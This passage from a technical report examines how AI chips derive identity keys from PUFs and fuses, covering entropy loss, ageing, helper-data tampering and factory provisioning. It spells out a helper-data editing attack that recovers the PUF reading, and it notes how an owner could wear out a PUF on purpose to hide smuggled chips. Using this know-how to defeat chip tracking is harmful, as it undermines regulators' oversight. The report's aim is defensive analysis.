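With perfect cells, m is 1,785 and 131 bits remain, enough for a 128-bit key. Real cells have less min-entropy. In the stricter test by Katzenbeisser and colleagues, SRAM had more than 80% of the ideal amount and ring oscillators less than 2%. Suppose each cell has 0.9 bits of min-entropy. Then m = 1,606.5, and 1,606.5 − 1,654 = −47.5, so the formula no longer guarantees that any bits remain. Guaranteeing 128 bits would require at least 0.998 bits of min-entropy per cell.

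In *Entropy Loss in PUF-based Key Generation Schemes*, Koeberl, Li and colleagues (2014) called this the "repetition code pitfall". They applied the formula to published designs and found that half of them kept no guaranteed entropy at 95% of the ideal min-entropy. A repetition code does especially badly by this measure because it gives up six of every seven bits before the outer code gives up any.

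But a guarantee of zero doesn't mean that anyone can work out the key. The formula has to hold for every source with the same min-entropy, including a contrived one whose unpredictability, unlike that of SRAM cells, lies entirely in the part that W reveals. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets*, stress that n − k is only an upper limit on the loss. Perfect cells reach this limit, while biased cells lose less. They derived tighter limits for biased cells and for cells that resemble their neighbours, and checked them against exhaustive calculations for small codes.

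Their formula for repetition codes applies directly to the example. Suppose that the cells are independent and that the shortfall to 0.9 bits comes from bias alone, which means that 53.6% of cells start as 1. For each group of seven, an attacker knows that the reading is one of two opposite patterns. The better guess is the one with more ones, and it is right 57.8% of the time. The min-entropy left in each group is therefore

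−log₂ 0.578 = 0.79 bits,

compared with 0.3 from the general formula. Over 255 groups this makes about 202 bits. The BCH code can reveal at most another 255 − 131 = 124, so at least 78 bits remain. An attacker's first guess at the key would be right with a probability of at most one in 3 × 10²³. That is too little for a 128-bit key, but the fix is cheap. Two such blocks, with 3,570 cells in all, leave at least 155 bits.

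This works only if the bias is mild. If 59.6% of cells start as 1, as *PUF for the Commons* measured, the same calculation gives only about 6 guaranteed bits per block. A designer would then need 22 blocks, or more than 39,000 cells, to guarantee 128 bits. In *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs*, Maes, van der Leest and colleagues similarly found that a design with an eightfold repetition code and a Golay code was secure only if the share of ones lay between 41.8% and 58.2%, even though they used Shannon entropy, a more lenient measure than min-entropy.

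Hashing has a cost of its own if the designer wants a mathematical proof. Dodis and colleagues show that the provable key length is

m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2,

where ε measures how far the key may be from perfectly random. They suggest 2⁻⁸⁰ as small enough in practice, which costs 158 bits, more than the 131 that one block of perfect cells has left. A provable 128-bit key would take three blocks. According to Delvaux and colleagues, practical designs often avoid this cost by using a standard cryptographic hash function and assuming that it behaves ideally. This seems a reasonable assumption, since the signature scheme that uses the key usually depends on a similar one.

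### Removing the bias

A designer can also remove the bias before applying the code. In the oldest method, from John von Neumann, the chip takes its cells in pairs and discards every pair that reads 00 or 11. It keeps the 0 from 01 and the 1 from 10. If each cell starts as 1 with probability p, independently of the others, 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so each kept bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The helper data must also list which pairs the chip kept. An attacker who reads this list learns that the two cells in each kept pair differ, but not which of them holds the 1.

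The method wastes at least three-quarters of the cells. With 59.6% ones, the chip needs about 7,400 cells to keep 1,785 bits, which leave the full 131 bits in the worked example. That is still far fewer than 39,000 cells. With 53.6% ones, the method needs about 7,200 cells, and using two blocks instead takes fewer. Maes and colleagues developed variants that need fewer cells, and report a 128-bit key from 4,890 cells when only 25% of them start as 1 and the error rate is 15%.

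Delvaux and colleagues agree that strongly biased PUFs need debiasing, but they think such PUFs mostly result from an avoidable asymmetry in the circuit. They also complain that Maes and colleagues presented the problem as open when an earlier scheme, index-based syndrome coding, already dealt with it. (One of the critics worked for Verayo, a PUF vendor, and three of the people they criticised worked for another, Intrinsic-ID.) Even after this kind of debiasing, the remaining bits can be easier to guess than they look if neighbouring cells tend to agree or if certain positions are more often 1 on every chip.

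### When the owner edits the helper data

The helper data is not secret, so makers can store it outside the chip, for example in flash memory on the circuit board. Reading it is harmless if the entropy accounting is right. But the owner of an AI chip can also alter the helper data, restart the chip and observe the result. Dodis and colleagues state that their 2008 proofs don't cover altered helper data or an attacker who can make the device enrol repeatedly.

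Suppose the helper data lists which cells to read, as cell selection and debiasing require. The owner edits one entry so that the chip reads cell B in place of cell A. If the two cells hold the same bit, the chip works as before. If they differ, the decoder has one more error to correct. Normally it would correct that error and the owner would learn nothing, so the owner first edits other entries until the chip fails on about half of its starts, then checks whether switching from A to B changes the failure rate. After enough restarts, the owner knows which cells hold the same bit as B. That leaves two candidates for the whole reading, one with every bit of the other flipped, and the owner can use the chip's public key to tell which is right. The attack takes time and a way to restart the chip automatically, but no laboratory.

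Editing W itself reveals less. With the code-offset construction and an ordinary linear code, a flipped bit in W has the same effect on the decoder whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1, so the owner can only find out which cells are unreliable. If the chip derives its key from R, the flipped bit carries into the recovered R and changes the key. If it derives the key from the random message, the decoder corrects the flipped bit like any other error and the key stays the same.

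The defence is to make the chip check its helper data. Dodis, Katz and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Authenticated Key Agreement from Close Secrets*, consider two parties who hold similar secrets and want to agree on a key by sending one message through a channel that an all-powerful adversary controls. For a PUF, the two parties are the chip at enrolment and the same chip later, and the message is the helper data. In practice, the chip can use a secret derived from R to compute a short authentication tag over all its helper data, including any list of cells. At each start it recovers R and recomputes the tag. If the tags differ, it must stop, because continuing with a wrong key would let the owner see whether the same wrong key came back each time, and so whether the decoder had succeeded.

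A maker could also write the helper data into OTP memory inside the chip, where the owner can't easily change it. But the helper data in the worked example is 1,785 bits, about seven times the size of a 256-bit fused key, so storing it there largely removes the benefit of using a PUF to avoid storing a key.

### When a chip enrols twice

A chip may enrol again because its error rate has grown, because new firmware uses a different code, or because the owner deliberately triggers it. Each enrolment publishes new helper data about the same cells. If both enrolments use the same linear code and the reading hasn't changed, the new helper data reveals nothing more, but if the codes differ, the two sets together can reveal R. In the worked example, each set gives 1,654 equations about the 1,785 bits of R. Two unrelated sets would give 3,308 equations, more than enough to solve for R if there were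 no noise between the two readings.

Even with the same code, noise can leak information about the cells' values. Some lightweight protocols use a "reverse" fuzzy extractor, in which the device sends new helper data in every session and a server does the decoding. Delvaux and colleagues showed that this repeated exposure can leak additional entropy, contrary to the inventors' claim. An eavesdropper can estimate every cell's error rate by comparing many sets of helper data. If more than half of the cells start as 1, a very reliable cell is more likely than average to be a 1, because cells that hold the less common value tend to be closer to the threshold between 0 and 1. If the cells are independent and unbiased, the eavesdropper learns nothing about their values from the error rates.

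Fuzzy extractors that stay secure over many enrolments are called reusable. Maes and colleagues offer a reusable version of their debiasing method that marks discarded pairs as blanks instead of closing the gaps. It needs 7,392 cells, compared with 4,890 for the ordinary version. Delvaux and colleagues confirm that it is reusable, though they call this a lucky side effect. More simply, the maker can burn a fuse that disables enrolment after the first time, but then the chip can't adapt if its cells drift.

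### A 256-bit key from a kilobyte

Bijnens and van der Leest (2024), in *SRAM PUF*, describe the commercial product that Synopsys acquired with Intrinsic ID. They say that it makes a 256-bit key from as little as 1 kB of SRAM, about 8,000 cells. The average error rate stayed below about 15% in all their tests, and the key comes out wrong less than once in 10¹² attempts. Even with 25% errors, they put the failure rate below one in 10⁹. Other designs give an idea of whether this is plausible:

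| Design | Cells | Key | Error rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, one block | 1,785 | up to 131 bits | 15% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Polar-code design cited by Pham and colleagues | 1,024 | 128 bits | 15% | 10⁻⁹ or lower |
| Schrijen and van der Leest | 8,415 | 128 bits | 21% | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Bijnens and van der Leest | about 8,000 | 256 bits | about 15% | below 10⁻¹² |

A kilobyte has room for four blocks of the worked example. At 0.9 bits per cell, and with bias as the only defect, they would leave at least 310 bits, enough for a 256-bit key. The four blocks together would fail about twice in a billion starts, so the product must use a stronger code to reach one failure in 10¹². At a 25% error rate, a single block would fail more than 40% of the time. Better codes exist, as the polar-code design shows, and the theoretical limit at that error rate is about 1,500 secret bits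 from 8,000 perfect cells. The vendor's reliability figures are therefore believable.

The key's security is harder to judge because Bijnens and van der Leest don't specify the code or the min-entropy per cell they assume. The older design by Schrijen and van der Leest shows why this matters. It repeats each bit 11 times, uses three blocks of a BCH(255,115) code, and hashes the resulting 345 secret bits down to 128 to allow for imperfect cells. They concluded that it suited all seven types of SRAM they tested, but in one type only 42% of cells started as 1. With that bias, each group of 11 cells keeps 0.50 bits of min-entropy, or 127 per block, while the BCH code can reveal up to 140, so the calculation can't guarantee that the key has any min-entropy. The key may still be hard to guess, but showing that would require either a tighter calculation for that code or a debiasing step.

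Bijnens and van der Leest also say that any change to the helper data, malicious or not, prevents the chip from reconstructing its key. That is the right behaviour, but it doesn't rule out the attack on the list of cells, which relies on observing when the chip fails. The chip prevents this attack only if it fails every time the list is edited, whatever the cells contain. An evaluator can test this by editing the helper data many times and checking that the failure rate never varies.

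## Does a PUF key survive years of use in a data centre?

The error correction in the worked example works well when 15% of the bits are wrong but fails regularly at 20%. Temperature and ageing can each add those few percentage points.

### Temperature and power

In *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested 28 microcontroller boards, 14 each of two closely related models. They averaged 50 power-ups of each board at 25 °C to get a reference, then compared it with 50 new readings at each of 10 °C, 25 °C and 50 °C. In one model, 3.9% of bits differed from the reference at 25 °C and about 5.3% at both 10 °C and 50 °C. In the other, 4.2% differed at 25 °C, 6.8% at 10 °C and 7.7% at 50 °C, and the worst reading differed in 11.4% of bits. Both models come from the same manufacturer and the same 90-nanometre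 process, so a designer can't rely on test results from a similar chip.

A PUF makes more errors the further the chip is from the temperature at which it was enrolled, whether hotter or colder. A chip would normally rebuild its key at start-up, before heavy work has heated it, so the maker should enrol the chip at about the temperature of a server that has just started.

Supply voltage has little effect on most SRAM PUFs, although AMD limits the PUF in its Versal chips to a nominal supply of 0.70 volts, according to *Black Key* (2021), a page in a developers' guide. How fast the voltage rises at power-up also matters little. In *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (2025), Masoumian, Maes and colleagues simulated rise times from 1 to 50 microseconds and found slightly fewer errors with slower rises.

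Reboots can cause more trouble. An SRAM PUF gives its start-up pattern only after a real power-off, but Zeinzinger and colleagues point out that an ordinary reset of an ARM microcontroller leaves the SRAM powered. The cells still hold whatever the last program wrote, so the chip can't rebuild its key. A short voltage dip that triggers a reset has the same effect. An AI chip with this weakness might lose its identity every time an operator rebooted it remotely, so its PUF should have its own power switch.

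### How a cell weakens its own preference

Ageing is harder to design for, because normal use slowly undoes the mismatch that set an SRAM cell's bit. The main cause is bias temperature instability (BTI). While a transistor is switched on, the voltage on its gate gradually creates and fills defects in and around the insulating layer, which raises the threshold voltage. Heat and higher supply voltages speed this up. Part of the shift disappears once the voltage is removed, but the rest is permanent.

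A cell may start as 1 because its left upper transistor has the lower threshold and turns on first at power-up. That transistor stays on while the cell holds the 1, so BTI raises its threshold. The right upper transistor is off and is unaffected, so the gap between the two thresholds shrinks. BTI moves the mismatch towards zero in this way in every cell that holds its start-up value.

Ring oscillators also age. The 2025 review *Extending Silicon Lifetime* describes an oscillator PUF for FPGAs that degrades 37% less with age than conventional ones.

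### Two years on sixteen boards

Wang and colleagues, who worked for the PUF vendor Intrinsic ID, measured this drift under normal conditions in *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers*. They switched 16 Arduino boards on and off from February 2017 to February 2019 at room temperature. Each cycle lasted 5.4 seconds, with the power on for 3.8 seconds, and the test produced about 175 million readings.

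The average error rate rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, a relative increase of 19.3%. The worst board reached 3.25%. The share of ones and the distance between boards hardly changed, so ageing made the bits less reliable without making them easier to guess. The drift was faster at the beginning than after the first year. Wang and colleagues explain that once a cell is nearly balanced, it sometimes starts with the other value, which ages the opposite transistor and pushes the cell back.

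They conclude that accelerated tests exaggerate ageing. In an earlier accelerated test of 65-nanometre chips, errors rose from 5.3% to 7.2% over the equivalent of two years. But their own test was unusually gentle. The boards were off for 30% of the time, which let the transistors recover, and they restarted every 5.4 seconds, so a nearly balanced cell could start with a different value each time. An AI chip may run for weeks without losing power, and at a much higher temperature. A cell that holds the same value all that time can age past the balance point and start consistently with the wrong bit.

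Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs*, saw this happen in some of the 832 cells on a 65-nanometre test chip. They let each cell hold its preferred value for 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours) at 2.5 volts instead of the normal 1.2. The average error rate rose from 0.78% to 7.93%, then fell to 5.50% after a day and a half without power and 5.33% after 14 days. Several cells that had always started with one value now always started with the other. Restarting the chip several times and taking a majority vote doesn't correct these errors, because the cells give the same wrong value each time.

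BTI could not explain all the changes. Transistors that are off but have a high voltage across them also shift, a process called non-conductive hot-carrier injection, and much of that shift was permanent. Because the voltage was extreme, the experiment is a poor guide to how soon cells fail. But it suggests that an operator whose chip can't rebuild its key should leave the chip unpowered for a day or two before giving up on it.

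### Eighteen weeks at 14 nanometres

In 2025, Masoumian and colleagues, several of whom work for Synopsys, tested FinFET memories, which are closer to those in AI chips. They heated two commercial boards, each with two 14-nanometre memories, to 75 °C while the cells held their start-up values, then measured the errors at 25 °C. At the start, 4% to 6% of the bits in the memories were wrong, and after 18 weeks the share was still below 13%.

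To convert this to normal use, they calculate how much faster the chips age when hot:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) / n].

Here E is −0.02 electronvolts, k is Boltzmann's constant, T₁ and T₂ are the test and normal temperatures in kelvin, and n is 0.25. For 75 °C and 25 °C, the result is 1.56, so 18 weeks in the oven correspond to 28 weeks at room temperature. But a heavily loaded GPU commonly runs at 60 to 80 °C, close to the test temperature, so for an AI chip the test covers only about four months of hard use.

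The error rate rose by 1 to 1.2 percentage points per month of normal use. Assuming the rise stays linear, Masoumian and colleagues expect an increase of at least 36 points in three years, which would take an initial error rate of 5% to at least 41%. No practical error-correcting code could recover a key from that reading, since even a reading from an unrelated chip would have only about 50% of its bits wrong.

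The straight line contradicts the paper's own ageing model, in which the threshold shift grows with the fourth root of time (n = 0.25), so it only doubles when the time increases sixteenfold. As long as the shift is small compared with the typical mismatch, the number of cells it flips is roughly proportional to its size, so errors should follow a similar curve. The table starts from 5% errors and a rise of 6 percentage points in the first half-year, at room temperature.

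| Time in use | Straight line | Fourth root of time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 11% |
| 1 year | 17% | 12% |
| 3 years | 41% | 14% |
| 10 years | 125% (impossible) | 18% |
| 25 years | impossible | 21% |

Running at 75 °C throughout would increase the rise by about 12%, which adds a point or two.

The simulation in the same paper also supports the curve. It models 400 cells at 75 °C for 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, after which 17.5% need correction. Applying the fourth-root rule to the measured memories gives 15% to 18% at that age. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the simulated transistors only approximate the real ones, but 41% looks far too pessimistic.

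Even at a rate of 17.5%, the worked example would fail about once in 400,000 starts. A data centre that restarted 100,000 chips a day would then have a failure every four days instead of once in about fifty years.

Masoumian and colleagues also understate how much faster their memories aged than the Arduino boards. They compare their 1 to 1.2% a month with the boards' 0.74%, but the first figure is in percentage points and the second is growth relative to the previous month's error rate. In percentage points, the boards gained only about 0.02 a month, one-fiftieth as much. The shorter test explains some of the difference, because ageing is fastest at the start. Heat, smaller transistors and the lack of breaks probably explain more, but no experiment has separated their effects.

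### Storing the opposite pattern

The chip can use this ageing to make the PUF more reliable by storing the opposite of each cell's preferred value. Schrijen and Tuyls's patent application *Method Of Reducing The Occurrence Of Burn-in* (2011) describes writing the inverse of an earlier reading to the cells after start-up. BTI then raises the threshold of the transistor that was slower to turn on, widening the gap between its threshold and that of the faster one. In *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*, Maes and van der Leest (2014) tested several ways of filling a 65-nanometre memory and found that some made the PUF more reliable over time.

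The same happened at 14 nanometres. With inverted patterns, the error rates in all four memories fell during the 18 weeks. In the simulation, only 4.5% of cells needed correction after 10⁸ seconds (about three years), compared with 17.5% without the remedy. At 4.5%, the key in the worked example would practically never fail.

The method needs no new circuit, but the firmware has to invert the corrected reading, which the chip recovers with its helper data, and not the latest raw one. Otherwise, a cell that started with the wrong value would become less likely to start with the right one over the following weeks.

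Zeinzinger and colleagues advise overwriting the PUF's start-up pattern after use so that other software can't read it, and add that this also slows ageing. But overwriting it with the inverted pattern doesn't hide it, since anyone who reads the inverted pattern can flip every bit and get the original. An AI chip that stored the inverted pattern would have to block all other software from that memory for as long as the chip was on, for months at a time.

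### Keeping only the stable cells

A designer can also choose cells with enough mismatch to withstand ageing. In *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram*, Torrens, Alheyasat and colleagues (2022) restarted a 65-nanometre memory 1,000 times and found that 8% of its 16,384 cells did not reliably start with the same value. They warn that the set of stable cells may change with age. Repeated restarts identify cells that are unreliable today but can miss cells that a small shift would later make unreliable.

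A safer method is to bias each cell towards 1 and then towards 0, and keep it only if its output stays the same. Bhargava and Mai, in *An Efficient Reliable PUF-Based Cryptographic Key Generator in 65nm CMOS*, did this with sense amplifiers, using a bias of 60 millivolts. Of the 4,096 circuits, 1,213 gave the same bit both times. They read these circuits 10,000 times at each of nine combinations of temperature and voltage, then another 230,000 times under normal and worst-case conditions, without an error. From this they estimated that the failure rate of a 128-bit key would be less than one in a million without an error-correcting code. The additional readings took about three weeks, which is too short to test ageing, although the margin should protect against small shifts of any kind.

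For SRAM, Santana-Andreo and colleagues measure how strongly each cell prefers one value using its data retention voltage, the supply voltage below which it loses a stored value. A strongly skewed cell keeps its preferred value however far the voltage falls, but loses the other value early. The 223 cells with the strongest preference, 27% of the total, made no errors before the stress, after it or during recovery. The 180-millivolt cut-off used to select these cells came from the same data that showed which cells had failed, so it needs testing on other chips before anyone relies on it.

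*A Reliable Low-area Low-power PUF-based Key Generator*, by Böhm, Bucci and colleagues at Infineon, describes a design that combines cell selection with a circuit that hardly ages. Each cell compares two n-type transistors, which are less prone to BTI than p-type ones in many processes, and gets power only while the chip reads it. Leaving out the weak cells reduced the error rate from just under 5% to at most 0.7% between −40 °C and 110 °C, and a simple code corrects the remaining errors. The team rebuilt keys more than five billion times on about 2,000 chips without a failure, which puts the average failure rate for new chips below about 6 in 10 billion rebuilds, with 95% confidence.

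Switching the PUF off between readings seems the best protection for an AI chip that runs for months, because the PUF needs to work for only a tiny part of the chip's life. This also avoids leaving an inverted copy of the secret in memory. It requires a dedicated circuit, but Böhm's array takes up only 0.003 square millimetres.

Nvidia has worked on both selection and deliberate ageing. Nvidia engineers Kudva, Sinangil and Tell apply a small bias to one stage of each cell in a 5-nanometre PUF and look for cells whose output changes. The Nvidia patent *Detection and mitigation of unstable cells in unclonable cell array* covers a similar selection step. A second patent, *Stability of bit generating cells through aging*, describes reading the cells, biasing them towards the opposite value and ageing them at enrolment, which applies the inverted-pattern idea before the chip goes into use. Nvidia's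 products may not use the methods in these patents.

### How close the evidence comes to an AI chip

No public test appears to have aged a PUF inside a data-centre AI chip. The nearest measurements cover temperature only. Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, in *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs*, a 2022 paper mostly by Intrinsic ID staff, read the SRAM of three chips:

| Chip | Process | Highest error rate |
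|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and cameras | 16 nm | 14% |
| NXP i.MX 8M Mini, a general-purpose processor | 14 nm | 10% |
| Xilinx Versal AI Core, a configurable chip with AI circuits | 7 nm | 11% |

Temperature had only a small effect, apparently because heat increases both the noise and the mismatch. For a 7-nanometre memory with 12% errors, the paper proposes a code that produces a 128-bit key from 992 cells and fails about once in a billion starts.

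These figures leave little margin for ageing. If the 7-nanometre memory aged like the 14-nanometre ones, its 11% would rise to about 20% after three years without a remedy, and the worked example would fail roughly once in a thousand starts. But nobody has shown that it ages at that rate. *Sram Puf Quality And Reliability Comparison* (2017) found that ageing made only a "reasonably small percentage" of bits unstable in 28- and 16-nanometre memories, while the 2025 study cites the same work as evidence that the effect is larger at 16 nanometres.

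How operators run the chips also affects whether the keys survive. Cells cannot recover during long runs without a power cut, and a quick restart reads them while errors are still near their peak. Operators would also discover failed keys only when they restarted the chips, so a power cut after a year of continuous running could reveal many failures at once.

Vendors still promise long lifetimes. Intrinsic ID's *SRAM PUF Technology* states a lifetime of more than 25 years, and Bijnens and van der Leest say a patented anti-ageing technique makes it possible to guarantee lifetime reliability. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC PUF Helper Data* (2022) promises the same key over the full rated temperature and voltage range for the life of the part. Intrinsic ID's error-correcting codes can handle an error rate of 25%, and the fourth-root estimate reaches 21% after 25 years, before any allowance for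 temperature. The 25-year claim is therefore plausible if the chip uses an anti-ageing technique, but otherwise doubtful. A regulator should ask for test results from the actual AI chip, aged at its working temperature with long periods of uninterrupted power.

### Do fused bits last longer?

A fused key avoids most of these problems. Blowing a fuse or programming an antifuse changes its resistance by a large factor, whereas a PUF cell may depend on a difference of a few millivolts. Small shifts in transistor thresholds therefore rarely change how a fused bit reads, and the chip can read the bits after an ordinary reset.

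Fused bits can still fail. If the programming pulse was too weak, the metal in a blown fuse may partly reconnect over time. In an unused antifuse, the voltage used to read the bit can break down the thin insulation over years and turn a 0 into a 1. Makers guard against this by testing each bit after programming with a stricter threshold than the chip uses later, and by adding spare copies or an error-correcting code. If each bit had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during the chip's life, a 256-bit key without error correction would fail in about one chip in four million.

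A PUF still faces some of these risks because its helper data has to be stored somewhere. AMD lets customers store it in fuses or in the boot image, the file from which the chip starts. If the helper data is lost, so is the key, even if every PUF cell still works. The maker can keep a backup of the helper data because it is public, whereas a backup of a fused private key would be another copy that someone could steal.

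### What a lost key costs

A chip that has lost its identity key can still train models, but it can no longer prove which chip it is. Under a location-checking scheme, its owner might have to arrange an inspection or replace a working processor, because to the regulator the chip looks the same as one that someone has removed from the network and smuggled abroad.

Frequent key failures would make it easier for a smuggler to hide missing chips. If one key in 100,000 failed each year, an owner with 100,000 chips would report about one failure a year, and an inspector could examine every case. If one in 1,000 failed, the owner would report about 100 a year, give or take 10 by chance. A smuggler could then remove ten chips and blame worn-out keys without making the total look suspicious.

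An owner might also wear out a PUF on purpose. In the 2025 study's ageing model, cells age almost four times as fast when the supply voltage is 10% above normal. This gives the owner an excuse for the missing key but no copy of it, and the excuse fails if the regulator insists on seeing the chip.

Early warning would reduce failures that are not caused by tampering. The decoder can count the errors it corrects, so the chip could report a rising count long before it reaches the decoder's limit. The chip should do this only after checking that nobody has altered the helper data, because the count would otherwise help an attacker who edits the list of cells. A chip that wraps its identity key could then enrol its PUF again before the key fails. If the key has already failed, the maker has to examine the chip, confirm that it is the same one, and certify a new key.

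## How is a key fused into a chip, and who could copy it on the way?

A foundry prints every die of a given model with the same masks, so a key that differs from chip to chip can't be part of the design. A machine has to write it into each die afterwards. Who could copy the key depends on where it was generated and who handles the chip before it ships.

### How fuses and antifuses store a bit

The simplest fuses are metal strips in the chip's top layer, which a laser either cuts or leaves whole. The beam has to reach the surface of the die, so the factory can only write these fuses before packaging. Laser fuses suit modern processes badly because the laser spot is too large and the cut can splatter molten metal (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*).

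An electric current blows an electrical fuse, or eFuse, without a laser. In the metal version, a large current melts a thin wire, as in a household fuse. Another version uses a strip of polysilicon, the material of older transistor gates, coated with silicide. Silicide is a compound of silicon and metal that conducts much better than polysilicon. The current moves the silicide towards one end of the strip and leaves the polysilicon whole. In one design, this raises the resistance from 150 ohms to more than 3,000, which is easy to detect.

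Advanced processes have made eFuses less attractive. Newer transistors have metal gates, so the fuses are now metal too, and blown ones can partly reconnect with age. The fuse also needs wide ends to connect it and carry away heat, so it hasn't shrunk along with the transistors. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Growing Need for OTP*, eFuse memories rarely exceed four kilobits. That is plenty for a 256-bit key, but a root of trust stores much more than a key in its fuses. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. The fields in its reference fuse map, in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, add up to 3,432 bytes, or about 27 kilobits.

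An antifuse starts as an insulator and becomes a conductor. Early types had a special insulating layer between the chip's metal wires, which took extra manufacturing steps. Modern ones use the thin oxide under a transistor's gate, which chip manufacturing already produces. Zonenberg and colleagues describe a single-transistor Synopsys cell whose gate lies partly over thick oxide and partly over thin oxide.

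1. To write a 1, the chip raises the gate to a high voltage and holds the cell's output wire at zero. Antifuses in general take about 6 to 10.5 volts.
2. The channel under the thick oxide starts to conduct, so the silicon under the thin oxide also stays near zero volts. The thin oxide now has the full voltage across it.
3. The thin oxide breaks down and permanently connects the gate to the channel. The thick oxide survives.
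4. To read the cell, the chip applies a lower voltage to the gate. If the oxide is broken, current flows through it and raises the output wire, which means 1. If it is intact, the wire stays low, which means 0.

Designers like this cell because it needs no additional masks or process steps, whereas flash memory needed eleven more masks in one 90-nanometre process. The cell also works with FinFETs. *High-Density FinFET One-Time Programmable Memory Cell With Intra-Fin-Cell-Isolation Technology* describes a version that breaks down at only 4 volts, at the corners of the fin, where the electric field is strongest. Each cell covers 0.076 square micrometres, so the cells for a 256-bit key would cover about 20 square micrometres. TSMC has built a 16-kilobit antifuse memory in its 5-nanometre process, so the technology is available for advanced AI chips. In *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable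 Memory*, Chou, Li and colleagues report fewer than one wrong bit in a billion and ten years of data retention at 125 °C.

### From blank die to finished chip

The foundry receives the chip's complete layout. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) points out that the foundry can reconstruct the netlist, the full list of logic gates and their connections, from this layout. Any secret the designer wires into the circuit is therefore the same in every die and available to the foundry.

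OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* sets out the later steps for another open-source root of trust:

1. The dies come off the production line with blank fuses and in a locked state.
2. At wafer test, needles touch the contacts of each die. The tester unlocks the die with a password-like token, checks and adjusts its circuits, and writes a device ID into its fuses. It can then lock the die again for transport.
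3. An outside assembly and test company, the test house, packages the dies.
4. At final test, the test house unlocks each chip, tests it again and switches it to its production state. The chip then gets its secrets and its certificate, a step called personalisation.
5. The certificate goes into a registry, where later owners can look it up.

The device ID is only a serial number. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, it may encode the wafer lot and the die's coordinates on the wafer, which helps the designer keep count of the chips.

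Caliptra follows a similar sequence and records each stage in fuses, so a chip can't return to an earlier one. This matters because the test stages open debugging ports that give deep access to the chip. The secret goes in only after the most open of these stages, and the ports close before the chip ships.

In OpenTitan's design, the only trusted devices on the factory floor are the chip and a provisioning appliance, which is a server with a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys without revealing them. The design does not rely on the foundry or the test house to keep anything secret.

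People sometimes call the resulting key "foundry-fused", although the foundry may never handle it. In the OpenTitan sequence, personalisation happens at the test house, using the appliance. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues at Google and Microsoft, describes three other arrangements. A company that designs chips for its own use writes the secrets and signs the certificates itself. If a vendor builds chips for such a company, the vendor writes the secrets, and the customer signs the certificates when the chips arrive. For chips sold on the open market, the vendor does both. A regulator told that a key is "foundry-fused" should ask whose machine generated it, in whose building, and who holds the signing key.

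### A key from outside the chip

In the injection scheme, the appliance generates the secret. OpenTitan's version works like this:

1. The tester loads personalisation software onto the chip, which checks the software's signature before running it.
2. The chip generates a temporary key pair. It sends out the public half and its device ID, with an authentication tag that only a chip sharing a secret with the appliance can compute.
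3. The appliance checks the tag, generates the chip's permanent secrets and signs a certificate.
4. It encrypts the secrets and the certificate so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read them.
5. The tester passes the encrypted package to the chip, which decrypts it and installs the secrets in its fuses and flash memory.
6. The chip derives its identity key and tests the public half against the certificate.

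The test house handles only encrypted secrets, so recording the traffic doesn't help it. But the appliance has held every secret it injected, so whoever controls its software could keep copies without leaving any sign on the finished chip.

Some makers deliberately keep a copy of the key. Intel's SGX lets a server run programs that the server's operator can't read, and each processor with SGX has two fused root keys. According to older Intel documentation described in heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel stores a copy of one of them, the root provisioning key, in an HSM in a protected data centre. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that Intel knows this key so that it can support attestation. Intel states that it removes all traces of the other, the root seal key, from its systems after burning it into the processor, but customers can't check this.

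### What happened to SIM-card keys

Copies of keys are most exposed when someone has to send them. A SIM card and its phone network authenticate each other with a shared secret key, so the network operator needs a copy of every key. Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards, wrote keys into the cards and sent the operators the copies in files.

The Intercept (2015) published documents from Edward Snowden showing that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had intercepted files of SIM keys in 2010. Many SIM makers sent these files by email or file transfer with weak or occasionally no encryption. In one two-week trial, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys by searching six email addresses. By June it had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia.

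Gemalto (2015) concluded that the operation probably happened, but said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where they could not have stolen keys in bulk. It had never supplied the Somali operator, and according to the documents only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges came from SIM makers. Gemalto had an obvious interest in limiting the damage, but both accounts agree that GCHQ targeted keys in transit, which did not require attacking the SIM cards themselves. GCHQ failed to get keys from Pakistani networks, and Gemalto says it was using a secure transfer system with those networks.

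An AI chip with a public-key identity needs no such files, since a verifier needs only the public key. The maker can have the HSM erase each private key once the chip has it. The HSM and its operators then remain the main risk, and they are a valuable target because one intrusion could expose the keys of a whole production run.

### A key the chip makes for itself

Generating the secrets on the chip removes that target. In OpenTitan's self-generated scheme, the chip produces its secrets with its own random number generator, writes them into its fuses and flash memory, and locks the fuses. It exports only its public key, with the same kind of authentication tag as before. The appliance checks the tag and returns a signed certificate.

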